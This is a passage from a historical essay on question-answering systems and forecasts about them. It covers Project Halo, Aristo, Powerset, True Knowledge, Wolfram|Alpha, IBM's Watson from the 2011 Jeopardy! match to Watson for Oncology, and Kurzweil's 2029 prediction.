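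The $100 therefore seems to reflect student wages, fast work or both. It is the cost of entering the information, so it presumably leaves out the years that SRI and its partners spent building Aura. Replacing engineers with students saved money, but a project can make that change only once, so there is no reason to expect the cost to fall another hundredfold over the next few years.

Even if the $100 figure is accurate, it does not show when a computer would answer questions like an expert. At that price Allen could have had a thousand textbooks encoded for $100 million, so money would no longer have been the main obstacle. But the program could answer only some of the questions about the encoded pages. Aura's designers had worked out beforehand that four kinds of knowledge (concepts, equations, diagrams and tables) would help to answer roughly half of the AP questions, and they never built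 the part for diagrams. The other questions required such things as reasoning about processes, making rough comparisons without numbers, and applying common-sense physics. Encoding more pages would not help the program answer questions it had no method for.

Halo did not produce rising scores on comparable exams, which a forecaster would need to extrapolate. SRI's program scored 49% in chemistry in the first trial, and Aura scored 18% on the new chemistry questions in the last. The exams and the encoders differed, so this may not be a real decline, but the scores give no basis for projecting improvement. Even with rising scores, programs would still have had to progress from AP science to open questions. Gunning and colleagues note that they avoided some of the difficulty of uncertainty by keeping to well-established science.

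Greaves did not make the mistake of reading a date off the price. He told Xconomy that the project was "going to change the world", but he would not go on record with a prediction of how long the software would need before it was ready for general use. Vulcan's 2003 press release had no date either. Halo is therefore the reverse of most of the forecasts so far. It had a well-defined capability, an independent exam and outside judges, and it made no promise about when. (Allen and Greaves wrote about the timing of much more powerful machines in a 2011 essay, which a later section covers.)

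### Aristo and the change of method

After the evaluation, Vulcan planned to have a team encode as much as possible of an introductory biology textbook and to give the program a full AP biology exam. The result would be an electronic textbook that could answer its reader's questions. Project Halo ended in 2013 without producing a Digital Aristotle.

Halo's successor was Aristo, a project at the Allen Institute for AI, which Allen founded in Seattle. Peter Clark, who had worked on Aura at Boeing, became its senior manager. *Project Aristo*, a page on the website of the software company Franz Inc., describes the project as "a new start" that built on Halo's experience. Aristo began with New York State's science test for fourth-graders, aged nine or ten, then moved on to the tests for the eighth and twelfth grades. The questions were much easier than those in first-year college chemistry, but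 Aristo had to read them in ordinary English, without a trained student to rewrite them first.

Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) recall in *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* that the best system scored only 59.3% on an eighth-grade science challenge in 2016. The technology news site GeekWire reports that by 2019 Aristo scored 91.6% on the eighth-grade test and 83.5% on the twelfth-grade one, and credits a combination of problem-solving methods. Clark and colleagues stress that Aristo built on the recent success of language models.

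Those models worked without anyone drawing diagrams of cells. To prepare one for an exam, researchers typically train it further on sample questions and answers. The model then scores each option by how well it fits the question, and the program chooses the option with the highest score. The model can match a question about something going "faster" to an option with the words "more rapidly" because the two are used in similar ways in its training text. Aura's designers had been right that no program in the 2000s could extract the precise rules they wanted from text, but the language models did well on school tests without producing such rules.

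Aristo's scores cover only multiple-choice questions without diagrams, and Clark and colleagues call the result a milestone but "not a full solution to general question answering". The test also didn't require the explanations Allen had originally wanted, which had counted for half the marks in the chemistry trial.

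## Search companies that promised answers, 2006 to 2010

Companies that wanted to sell answers to the public had to show results much sooner than Halo, which Paul Allen could fund for a decade without a customer. Powerset, in San Francisco, analysed the grammar of Wikipedia's sentences. True Knowledge, in Cambridge, England, built a database of facts and drew conclusions from them. Wolfram Research, the Illinois company behind the mathematical software Mathematica, built Wolfram|Alpha to calculate answers from data that its staff had checked.

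All of them wanted to give an answer where Google gave a list of links, although CBS News reported that True Knowledge presented its engine as a complement to search engines. Some of the publicity promised much more than looking up facts. True Knowledge's launch text, copied by ProVideo Coalition, promised "a reasoned answer", and a company statement in ArnoldIT's *True Knowledge* (2009) promised "instant answers to complex questions". But nearly all the questions reviewers tried were factoid questions.

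### Powerset: parsing every sentence

Powerset licensed its language software from PARC, a research subsidiary of Xerox. In *Powerset Aims to Leapfrog Google*, a news report from early 2007, the PARC researcher Danny Bobrow explained the idea with the question "Who was Spielberg married to before Kate Capshaw?" Google could not give the answer, Amy Irving, because her name is not in the question.

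A former employee describes the method in *Powerset’s natural language search system* (2012). Before users asked questions, the software parsed every sentence to work out the grammatical role of each word. Many sentences have more than one possible meaning, and *World-Wise Web?* (Waters, 2008) reports that the PARC software kept the possible meanings until the end, then chose the most likely one. Powerset could store a relation between two people from a sentence such as "Spielberg married Amy Irving in 1985", along with synonyms for "married". It analysed the question in the same way, looked for stored relations that matched, and showed the passage with the matching words highlighted. If nothing matched, it searched for keywords as other engines did.

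The former employee would call the output a summary tailored to the query rather than question answering. A colleague made a similar point in the comments on Language Log's *Powerset bought by Microsoft* (2008). When a reader asked how the software told fact from fiction in Wikipedia, she answered that it didn't, because "we are a search engine not a Q/A system".

In Redmond Channel Partner's *Search Startup Ready To Challenge Google* (2007), Barney Pell, the chief executive, claimed "the best natural-language search technology that has ever been developed" and suggested that Google had "plateaued". His main reason was the licence from PARC, which had worked on the problem for 30 years. The plan also depended on cheap computing. The former employee estimates that parsing made indexing perhaps 100 times as expensive as keyword indexing. If computing prices halve every two years, a hundredfold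 fall takes about thirteen years. The cost of parsing probably helps to explain why Powerset started with Wikipedia instead of the whole web.

Early tests went badly. Blumauer, in *Natural Language Search*, asked a preview version who the president of the United States was and got related articles but no answer. It gave the street, Getreidegasse, as Mozart's birthplace, and did not give the correct distance from London to Paris. Ask.com and START, a question-answering site online since 1993, answered all three questions correctly.

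Powerset did better after its public launch in May 2008. The Christian Science Monitor's *Forget Jeeves, ask Powerset* reports that Powerset found the date of Napoleon's invasion of Russia. It also gave Chile's population whether the reviewer asked for "the population" or "how many people", while Google answered directly only when the question used the word "population".

Charlene Li, an analyst at Forrester Research, had doubted that Powerset could cope with such rewording, giving the example of "What caused the collapse of Enron?" and "What caused the downfall of Enron?", which are the same question. But that question is also open, so it would be hard even for a program that could match every synonym. An expert would have to decide how much to blame on fraud, on the auditors and on the underlying business. A program that highlights a sentence in Wikipedia gives one writer's view without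 weighing it against others.

Microsoft agreed to buy Powerset on 1 July 2008 for an estimated $100 million, according to Wikipedia's *Powerset (company)*. On Language Log, an employee expected Microsoft's resources to "rapidly" extend the technology to the entire web. Theo Vosse, who had written a commercial question-answering system, replied that Powerset answered nonsensical questions and would be difficult to extend. Microsoft moved the team into its own search business and never released a version of Powerset for the whole web.

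### True Knowledge: a database that draws conclusions

William Tunstall-Pedoe, the founder of True Knowledge, took the opposite approach and stored facts in a formal language so that the program would not have to read. Tunstall-Pedoe (2010), in *True Knowledge*, explains how the program handled "What is the capital of France?":

1. It compared the question with about 1,200 templates. One of them split it into "is the capital of" and "France".
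2. It looked up what the phrases could mean. "France" could be the country or the national football team, as in "Who is the captain of France?"
3. It rejected the football team, because only a governed area can have a capital.
4. It searched for whatever is the capital of France at the present time, and returned the answer.

The program used about 1,500 rules to derive further facts when a question required them. For example, if Big Ben is in London and London is in the United Kingdom, then Big Ben is in the United Kingdom. During a demonstration, Tunstall-Pedoe entered the details of Anthony Ha, a VentureBeat reporter. Ha could then ask whether he was older than Britney Spears, which no web page stated, and the program compared their birth dates. In an earlier test, VentureBeat asked when California's governor was born, and the program first worked out that the governor was Arnold Schwarzenegger.

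In *True Knowledge*, Simmons describes asking the program who wrote *Jurassic Park*. It could not answer and prompted him to add the missing facts. Once he had entered *Jurassic Park* as a film and Michael Crichton as its author, the program answered the question. But when he tried to add that *Jurassic Park* is also a book, the program rejected the entry because it had a rule that a film cannot be a book. The rule is sensible, but people use the same title for the film and the novel, and Simmons should have created a separate entry for the novel.

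The company called its site a "Wikipedia for Facts" and counted on volunteers to extend it. By February 2010 the site held 240 million facts, but volunteers had supplied fewer than one in a thousand of them. Most of the rest came from existing databases and Wikipedia. The volunteers' facts were unusually useful, since more than 10% of the site's answers relied on at least one of them.

Tunstall-Pedoe also published an estimate of how far the program had got, which few founders do. He imagined every question that English speakers have in daily life and that a person could answer from an online source without great effort. Using a rough substitute for this set, which involved some guesswork, he put the results at:

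| Share of questions | What the program needed |
|---|---|
| 17% | Nothing, as it already answered them |
| 36% | More facts |
| About 20% | More templates or rules |
| The remaining 27% or so | New technology, or a reply that someone had written in advance |

"How do I remove the battery from my iPhone?" belongs in the last row, because the answer is a set of instructions. Most open questions are not in the table, because nobody can simply find their answers online.

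The company struggled to make money from the technology. In *Make it Brilliant and They Will Come*, Tunstall-Pedoe (2015) says the large search companies were interested in licensing it but never signed a deal, partly because it was slow and partly because they preferred their own inventions. He then let Google index millions of the program's answers, which brought in visitors, but Google changed its ranking in February 2011 and halved the traffic. In January 2012 the company launched a phone assistant called Evi. Amazon bought the company that October, and Tunstall-Pedoe went on to work on the Echo, Amazon's talking speaker.

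### Wolfram|Alpha: calculation instead of reading

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the creator of Mathematica, also decided against having a program read the web. Wolfram (2009) argued in *Wolfram|Alpha Is Coming!* that a search engine can answer only questions that somebody has answered before, because a program can't calculate with ordinary text. His staff and outside experts therefore put data into computable form and wrote the methods of each field as program code.

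*computational engine* (2009), a magazine feature copied on a blog, describes a decision that a query about the nutrients in "milk" would return an average, while "skim milk" would return a specific value. To find the calcium in three glasses of skim milk, a program of this kind picks out the main words, finds the figure for one glass and multiplies it by three. It cannot determine whether an adult should drink three glasses a day, because that depends on diet, age and disputed studies, and there is no formula for weighing them.

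Tunstall-Pedoe thought Wolfram|Alpha was the closest system to his own, but it had no ontology and did no complex parsing. Adding a subject to Wolfram|Alpha required new code, while adding one to True Knowledge mostly required new facts. Wolfram|Alpha had about 6 million lines of code by then. Wolfram's approach gave his company more control over quality but required a large staff.

Technologizer's *Wolfram|Alpha* (2009) called the site "a work in progress" at launch, but also the most interesting research tool since Wikipedia. Nova Spivack, who had forecast the decade of Web 3.0, had written that it could be as important as Google. The site never had an audience close to Google's, but Wolfram's company kept it running, and it outlasted Powerset and True Knowledge as a public website.

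### What the founders said about timing

Most of the dates were for product launches.

| Who | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Powerset, early 2007 | Launch by the end of 2007 | Opened in May 2008, for Wikipedia only |
| Steve Newcomb, Powerset co-founder, early 2007 | In "five or ten years", people would look back on keywords as a thing of the past | People still typed keywords into search engines in 2017 |
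| Tunstall-Pedoe, July 2008 | Public launch in the first half of 2009 | Still in a closed test that spring; began opening its answers to Google in June |
| Wolfram, March 2009 | Launch in two months | Launched in May 2009 |

IT World Canada reported Powerset's original launch date. Search Engine Land's *Changes At Natural Language Search Company Powerset* later reported that the company hoped to launch in mid-2008 but thought it might not launch until 2009.

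Newcomb's remark is the only real forecast in the table, and it is about how people would ask questions, not how good the answers would be. He was partly right, since by 2017 many people spoke whole questions to their phones. None of the founders gave a date for expert-level answers. Tunstall-Pedoe's stated goal was "Answering any question, in any language, in one second or less". Wolfram promised only to answer factual questions, wrote that the project would never be finished, and thought computers were "still very far away" from understanding large amounts of text on the web.

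Google's leaders made looser predictions. In *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*, Goertzel (2007) quotes co-founder Larry Page on an ultimate search engine that "would understand everything in the world", and reports that Page thought artificial intelligence could arrive in a few years. Goertzel, an AI researcher, also recalls Peter Norvig introducing him at a talk. Norvig joked that he had entered "human-level intelligence" in Google's planning software for 2030, and that a colleague had scheduled the Macintosh version for 90 days later. Goertzel took the date half seriously, but he was paraphrasing a joke from memory, so the date should not count as Norvig's forecast.

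### The case for statistics

Oren Etzioni, whose group had built the review-ranking program Opine, thought people would never assemble enough knowledge by hand. In his slides for *Open Information Extraction at Web Scale*, he lists Cyc and volunteers among the possible sources of knowledge and concludes that acquiring it "has to be automatic". He favored machine reading, which he and two colleagues had proposed in 2006.

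Their program TextRunner extracted statements from web pages without a list of relations to look for. From a sentence about kale, it might take "kale", "is high in" and "calcium". *Open Information Extraction from the Web* (Banko, Cafarella and colleagues, 2007) reports that TextRunner's 11 million most probable statements included over a million concrete facts and over 6.5 million assertions that were more abstract. In a comparison on ten common relations, 12% of TextRunner's extractions were wrong, compared with 18% for an earlier program from the same group.

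Etzioni and two colleagues then combined such statements to answer "What vegetables help prevent osteoporosis?" One page says that kale is high in calcium and another that calcium helps prevent osteoporosis, so the program answers "kale". The program does more than extract a phrase, because no single page has to state the conclusion. But short statements like these leave out most of what a doctor would want to know, such as how much kale a person must eat, how much of the calcium the body absorbs, and whether trials found fewer fractures.

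Etzioni's argument concerned where knowledge should come from and did not depend on a date. Others in the field made careful promises. In R&D World's *Software Comprehends what Humans Write* (2010), the Stanford researcher Chris Manning described the challenge as getting computers to understand "at least a reasonable amount of what they read".

In 2009, three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, made the best-known argument for statistics in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. They pointed out that the most successful language programs, for speech recognition and translation, relied on huge tables of how often short sequences of words occur. Simple methods with a lot of data consistently beat elaborate methods with less. They also described a program that filled holes in photos with pieces of other photos. It did poorly with thousands of photos and quite well with millions.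 Like Lenat, they believed in a threshold, but they could point to a program that had crossed one.

They objected to formal knowledge partly because of its cost. They cited Halo's figure of $10,000 a page, which would come to $10 quadrillion for the web's trillion pages. Even at the $100 a page that Greaves later claimed, the total would be $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced in a year. They also repeated several of Norvig's 2006 objections to the semantic web.

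Even formal labels would not have removed the problem of meaning. A table may label "HP" as a company without showing which one. It is probably Helmerich & Payne if the column lists stock symbols, and Hewlett-Packard if the column lists large technology firms. A program can learn to use such context from millions of other tables. It can also learn that two column headings are synonyms if they rarely appear in the same table but appear alongside the same other headings, which is one way to address Li's problem with "collapse" and "downfall".

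The Noisy Channel's *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) collected reactions, some of them angry, to the essay by Halevy and colleagues. One critic agreed that there was a "goldmine" in unstructured data but was upset by how the essay treated structure. However, its authors had called the choice between hand-coded knowledge and statistics a "false dichotomy", and they had praised the kale program, which used both logic and a large collection of text.

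The essay has no dated forecast and does not predict expert-level answers. At most, it suggests that a trillion words of web text might be enough to model some tasks fully, though nobody yet knew how to extract such a model from them. The success of later language models confirmed the value of large amounts of unlabelled text. Halevy and colleagues also recommended counting actual words and warned that abstract representations tend to lose information, but the language models of the 2020s instead convert words into long lists of numbers whose meaning nobody specified in advance.

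## IBM's Watson: from a 2008 workshop to a quiz show and the clinic

In February 2008 IBM hosted a two-day workshop on the state of question answering, with researchers from companies and universities. In the workshop's report, finished that December, David Ferrucci and colleagues proposed varied contests instead of another roadmap. One was a quiz show, which isn't surprising, since Ferrucci, the lead author, was already running the IBM project that became Watson, and 14 of the 21 authors worked for IBM.

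### Five challenge problems

| Problem | What the program has to do | What it tests most |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | Answer 500 questions from about a million news articles, within a week | Accuracy |
| TAC, a new NIST contest | The same with 3.2 million blog posts, including questions about opinions | Coping with informal, ungrammatical text |
| *Jeopardy!* | Win quiz games against a champion | Confidence, speed and range of subjects |
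| Learning by reading | Read one textbook, then answer and explain questions that require inference | Reasoning |
| Sustained investigation | Help an analyst research a complex report through a long dialogue | Working with a user |

Ferrucci and colleagues rated the problems from 0 to 10 on eight measures. Three were accuracy, speed and range of subjects. Two more were the difficulty of the language in the questions and in the sources. Another was how well the program had to serve its user, for instance by explaining its answers. "Question difficulty" meant the amount of reasoning needed to get from the sources to the answer, and "confidence" meant how reliably the program could predict whether its answer was right.

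Ferrucci and colleagues called the ratings "qualitative and subjective", but they still show what each contest would leave out. *Jeopardy!* was rated about as easy as TREC in question difficulty, because most of its questions are factoids. Learning by reading, which grew out of Project Halo and a pilot study for DARPA, was rated much harder but covered only one textbook. The eight measures did not include the complexity of the answer, which Ferrucci and colleagues left for future work. Their example was "What caused the Sudanese civil war?", which might need several sentences about connected events. Answer complexity would probably have separated open questions from factoids better than any of the eight measures did.

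The workshop's main idea, which Ferrucci and colleagues called a hypothesis, was that solving a balanced set of such problems would produce a general ability to answer questions, which companies could then adapt to new uses at a predictable cost. This was a sensible response to the narrow tuning of TREC systems, since a program that has to do well at five different tasks can't be tuned to just one. But a program could reason well about one biology textbook and still only retrieve facts about everything else.

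They seem to have recognised this problem. Ideally a program would answer difficult questions on many subjects, but in the near term they expected a trade-off between the two, partly because people would have to put the knowledge needed for complex reasoning into formal language by hand. They set no date for overcoming it, and no date for expert-level answers. Even sustained investigation, the closest of the five to an analyst's work, left the analyst to write the report. (A later section covers programs that now write such reports.)

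### How Watson answered a clue

IBM put most of its own effort into the quiz show. It wanted a public challenge as popular as that of Deep Blue, its chess computer. In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants hear a clue and race to press a buzzer. The one who answers wins the value of the clue if right and loses it if wrong. The producers agreed to leave out clues that involved pictures, sounds or special instructions from the host. During a game, Watson had no connection to the web and could use only its stored encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles, databases and other texts.

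Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, use the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" to explain part of the method. The whole process would go roughly like this:

1. Watson analyses the clue. The answer will take the place of "He", so it should be a man, and he should be the person who received the pardon.
2. It searches its stored texts and extracts several hundred candidate answers. The sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974" supplies both Ford and Nixon.
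3. It runs quick tests, such as whether each candidate is the right type of thing, and keeps about 100. Ford and Nixon both pass.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the clue and searches again for passages that mention the candidate along with the words of the clue.
5. More than 50 scoring programs examine this evidence. One counts the words that the clue and the passage share, and another looks for long matching sequences. Ford and Nixon score almost the same on both. A third program compares the grammar and finds that Nixon is the one who received the pardon, so Nixon moves ahead.
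6. Watson merges different names for the same person and combines the scores into one probability that its best answer is right. It has learned how much weight to give each score from old clues with known answers.
7. It decides whether to buzz.

The last decision, whether to buzz, is a bet. If the clue is worth $800 and Watson has a probability *p* of being right, buzzing gains an average of 800*p* − 800(1 − *p*) dollars, or 800(2*p* − 1). At 90% confidence that is a gain of $640, and at 40% it is a loss of $160. If we ignore the other players, Watson should buzz whenever its confidence is above 50%. In practice it also considered the state of the game.

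Other scoring programs did small amounts of reasoning. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, Watson's two best candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and it ruled out Thoreau because he was born in 1817. When the question is which country has the longest border with Chile, a simple search favours Bolivia, because newspapers often covered the two countries' border dispute. Watson chose Argentina, which had more support from geographical data and from the wording of reliable sources.

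Watson still relied mostly on the extraction method, but had many more ways of checking each extract. Formal knowledge helped with the checking but rarely supplied the answer. Watson could look up the answer in a database for fewer than 2% of clues, partly because the answers were so varied. A sample of 20,000 clues named 2,500 types of answer, and the 200 most common types covered less than half the sample.

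The method also did not have to explain its answers in a way that a person would accept. The workshop report had distinguished between justifications that a program uses internally to judge its own answers and those that convince a user. *Jeopardy!* tests only the first kind, since contestants do not have to give reasons for their answers.

### From 13% to the 2011 match

IBM's existing system, PIQUANT, had ranked among the top three to five systems at TREC. After the team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13% of the clues right. The table compares this result with Watson's later results and those of people who won games on the show.

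| | Share of clues answered | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, all clues | 100% | 13% |
| PIQUANT, only its most confident answers | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical winner of a game | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, over 74 straight wins | 62% | 92% |

The second column matters because good confidence estimates can make up for limited knowledge. Suppose two programs can each find the right answer to 40 of 100 clues, and each chooses 50 clues to answer. If one has perfect confidence estimates, it will include all 40 and get 80% of its 50 answers right. If the other's estimates are no better than chance, it will in effect choose 50 clues at random and get about 40% right.

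The human players' results are not quite comparable with Watson's, because they had to beat two opponents to the buzzer, whereas Watson could answer any clue in these tests. In practice games against former contestants, Watson won 64%. At the end of 2008, it took two hours to answer a question on one processor. By 2010, the team had spread the work over 2,500 processor cores and cut the time to three to five seconds. By then, about 20 researchers had run more than 5,500 experiments in three years, and progress was slowing because the remaining problems were either very hard or affected few clues.

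The team also tried the system on TREC questions, a small test of the workshop's hypothesis. In 2010 Watson's underlying system answered 51% of them correctly without any adaptation and 67% with it. An earlier adaptation had taken only a few weeks. These results are good evidence that the method worked beyond one contest, but both contests consisted mainly of factoid questions, so they provide little evidence about whether it would work for harder reasoning.

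IBM recorded the final game on 14 January 2011 at its research laboratory in Yorktown, New York, according to Ferrucci (2013), and the match aired a month later. Watson beat Jennings and Brad Rutter, another champion, with winnings of about $77,000. It made one famous mistake, answering "Toronto" to a clue about American cities. The tests on thousands of clues were better evidence of what Watson could do than the match, which viewers took as the proof. Ferrucci and his team had warned that a few games, with their large bets and lucky choices, were too small a sample to measure how well a system answers questions.

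### The promise of a medical product in 18 to 24 months

On 17 February 2011, the day after the last episode, IBM (2011) announced a joint research project with Nuance, a speech-recognition company, and wrote that they expected "the first commercial offerings from the collaboration to be available in 18-24 months". That meant between August 2012 and February 2013. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reported the earlier end of the range, 18 months.

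IBM argued that doctors have far more to read than they have time for. Watson could quickly go through textbooks, journals and earlier cases for a doctor considering a diagnosis, and might suggest possibilities the doctor had missed. In the press release, IBM promised to "assist" doctors and help them find the most likely diagnosis and treatment. It did not promise to replace them or match a specialist. According to Vuori's (2023) summary of a business-school case, senior managers and the media went further, claiming that Watson's diagnostic features would soon surpass the best doctors.

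The announcement was a sales claim that gave a date but did not specify how accurate the product would be or who would decide whether it worked. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021) quotes an IBM advertisement that was broader and mentioned health care, finance, law and academia. Lohr reports that Watson's lead scientist was urging caution inside the company at the time.

In November 2013, nine months after the later deadline, Pink Sheet's *Watson, M.D* (2013) described Watson as "in medical school", based on a presentation by IBM and the Cleveland Clinic. IBM had also been working with a health insurer to speed up approval of medical tests, which a generous judge might count as an early commercial product. Its main product for treatment advice, Watson for Oncology, went on sale in about 2014. The forecast launch date was therefore wrong by a year or so, which is not unusual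 for software. The product also did much less than people had expected from the quiz show, which was a more serious problem than the delay.

### Why patients were harder than clues

By the time Watson beat the champions, it was good at matching a short clue to a passage that contained the answer. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017), a paper by IBM researchers and former colleagues, explains why this is not enough to diagnose a patient. One of its examples is a 32-year-old woman with diabetes and failing kidneys. Her blood has too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, but her red cells look normal, and the task is to work out what is wrong with her.

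Probably no document describes this woman. A doctor reasons that low haemoglobin means anaemia, and that normal-looking cells narrow down the type. The kidneys make erythropoietin, a hormone the body needs to produce red blood cells, and a lack of it causes this type of anaemia. Her kidneys are failing, so a lack of erythropoietin is the likely cause. Watson could find the fact behind each step in a textbook, but somebody has to decide which facts to look for and put them together.

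WatsonPaths, an extension of Watson, was designed to do this. It split the case into findings, sent Watson short questions about each one, such as what a condition causes, and joined the answers in a diagram. It then calculated how strongly the whole diagram supported each possible answer. The researchers tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions from medical exam preparation books, where guessing would get about 20% right.

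| | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions | Other 344 questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text search | 30.6% | 41.0% | 26% |
| Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% | 37% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% | 41% |

The reasoning step clearly helped, especially when one finding ruled out a diagnosis that otherwise looked likely. Plain Watson did well when a single phrase pointed to the disease. Watson also treated every detail of a long case as potentially important, so irrelevant details could obscure the right answer. But even WatsonPaths got most of the remaining questions wrong, including those about treatment. The workshop had expected much the same trade-off in 2008, and it appeared here on questions that had one right answer, listed among the options.

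Real patient records were messier than exam questions. Slides on the NIST website contrast these records with "Doctor's Dilemma", a quiz for physicians that IBM used as training material. A quiz question lists four symptoms, and the physician has to name the syndrome. In hospital records, doctors copy and paste each other's notes, misspell words, use inconsistent abbreviations and leave old problems on the list, so parts of a record contradict each other. Even on the exam texts, the program that picked out medical findings for WatsonPaths found only 65% of them, and 29% of what it picked out was wrong.

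Watson also had difficulty reading the research literature. Mark Kris, who led its training at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, told IEEE Spectrum that what a doctor takes from a study "may not be the major point of the study" (BigDATAwire, 2021). A doctor might change a treatment because of a side effect that the researchers mention only in passing. In *How IBM Watson Overpromised and Underdelivered on AI Health Care* (Strickland, 2019), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that programs missed subtle clues in medical text that a human doctor would notice, but he still thought they could be useful without full understanding.

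The biggest difference was that treatment questions often have no agreed answer. IBM had trained Watson to estimate its confidence using thousands of old clues with known answers. A reporter from the health news site STAT watched three Sloan Kettering oncologists try to supply such answers for bladder cancer, for a 2017 investigation that appeared in Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The doctors discussed whether Watson should recommend bladder removal or more chemotherapy with radiation for patients whose cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said removal seldom cured these patients. Watson displayed its first choice in green, alternatives in orange and bad options in red. The doctors could not always decide which colour a treatment deserved, and one of them said, "There's a lack of evidence."

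They chose anyway, because the program needed an answer. Watson could skip the quiz show clues that were hardest for it, but doctors in a hospital most want advice on the hardest cases.

### What Watson for Oncology did

STAT found that Watson's recommendations came from the choices of the couple of dozen Sloan Kettering physicians who trained it. It searched the literature only for studies to display beside a recommendation. Low (2018) describes specialists and engineers adjusting the output until it agreed with the doctors' judgement. They did not train Watson on data about whether patients survived.

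Such records would have been hard to get. Lynda Chin, who led a separate Watson project at MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, told STAT that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to find useful patterns. Often nobody records what happens to patients. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Reality Check for IBM's AI Ambitions*, Paul Tang, a doctor who worked for Watson Health, asked his wife's surgeon when she would be back to normal after her knee replacement, but the surgeon, who performed the operation routinely, didn't know.

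Watson for Oncology was therefore quite close to an old-fashioned expert system. Specialists supplied its judgements case by case, as chemists had supplied rules to Dendral, and had to update them by hand. Kris said that the guidelines for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had once changed within a week, and that Watson could not be changed nearly as fast. After almost six years, the team had trained it on seven types of cancer, without the range of subjects that had made Watson impressive on television. According to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*, IBM had given up the idea of building a general practitioner early on and aimed for an expert on a few cancers.

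Andrew Seidman, one of the Sloan Kettering doctors who led Watson's training, defended this design to STAT. He said the best guide after randomised trials was the experience of specialists who had treated thousands of patients. A doctor in a small hospital might go years between cases of a rare cancer, and could use Watson to find out what Sloan Kettering would do. This seems a reasonable way to share expertise, but Watson was delivering expert-level answers that people had supplied.

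It also made the usual evidence for Watson hard to interpret. Hospitals reported how often its recommendations agreed with those of their own cancer specialists. Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* repeats a figure of 99% for 1,000 cases at the University of North Carolina. STAT found rates of up to 96% for some cancers in some countries, but about 33% in an unpublished study at a Danish hospital, which then decided not to buy the system.

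A high rate suggests that local doctors treat patients much as Sloan Kettering does. A low rate may mean that Watson gave bad advice, or that Danish doctors follow different guidelines or have different drugs available. Neither rate shows whether patients did better with Watson. Almost all the studies STAT found came from paying customers or had IBM staff among the authors, and as of 2017 they had appeared only as conference abstracts. In a fairer test, outside specialists would have rated recommendations without knowing which came from Watson, and researchers would then have followed the patients.

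Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, rejected the suggestion that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product. He said nobody had done a randomised trial of parachutes. But parachutes don't need a trial because nearly everyone who jumps without one dies. The difference between two cancer treatments is usually too small for doctors to see without a trial, which is why the bladder cancer session was so difficult.

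### MD Anderson and the end of Watson Health

MD Anderson's project was the most expensive public failure. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million, much of it on outside consultants, using Watson to develop its own adviser for cancer treatment, then ended the partnership in February 2017. An audit found that the project had broken several of the hospital's purchasing rules, but those violations do not show that Watson's advice was bad. Chin told STAT that "teaching a machine to read a record is a lot harder than anyone thought," and her team also struggled with how to test whether the advice was safe. IBM replied that her project was separate from Watson for Oncology, which Sloan Kettering's specialists had checked before its release.

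Elsewhere the results were mixed. By 2017, more than 50 hospitals had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, and Watson products cost $200 to $1,000 per patient. At one of these hospitals, in Florida, Watson recommended a chemotherapy for a 73-year-old lung cancer patient that the doctors had already chosen. The oncologist found the accompanying articles reassuring but learned nothing new. Many doctors in India and Southeast Asia said that Watson saved time and helped more patients get good care, although it didn't always suit local practice or budgets. In July 2018, news reports described potentially dangerous advice from Watson, but Futurism's *Digital Doctors* notes that the advice concerned hypothetical patients.

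Many physicians remained hopeful. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean cancer specialist who had used the product, said it was at the "toddler stage" and that doctors should help it grow. Dark Daily reports that Kris still saw "extraordinary potential" in 2019 and called the work "a long haul". Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School thought IBM might have oversold Watson, but he also expected AI to transform medicine eventually. Their complaint was mostly about timing and marketing, and the record supports it. IBM had promised a product within two years when its own scientists' tests showed that the underlying research was still far from reliable.

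IBM tried to buy the patient data that Watson lacked. Fortune (2015) reported that IBM had acquired Explorys, which had data on 50 million people, and Merge Healthcare, a medical imaging company, for $1 billion. According to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*, IBM spent $4 billion on four such companies and then didn't know what to do with them. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm.

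## Forecasts from computer power: the 2029 date

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecast on the falling price of computing rather than on any particular system. According to La Nación's *Es científico, trabajó en Google*, he predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test within 30 years. In this test, described by the British mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and at least one person and tries to identify the computer. Kurzweil kept 2029 as the date for human-level machines in his 2024 book, as Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports, and he now thinks that date may be too cautious.

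### Brain-scale computing for a dollar

The argument has three premises:

1. The human brain performs about 10^16 (ten million billion) calculations per second.
2. The price of computing falls at a steady exponential rate, and by 2029 this much will cost about a dollar.
3. Researchers' ability to scan and model the brain also grows exponentially, so they will learn its methods in time to program them.

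Kurzweil concludes that computers will have the hardware and software to match human intelligence, and will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* summarises the version of this forecast in his 2005 book. The figures of 10^16 and one dollar come from a passage in a 2007 technology column, which 极客世界's *Web 2.0 到 web 4.0* reprints in English below a Chinese translation.

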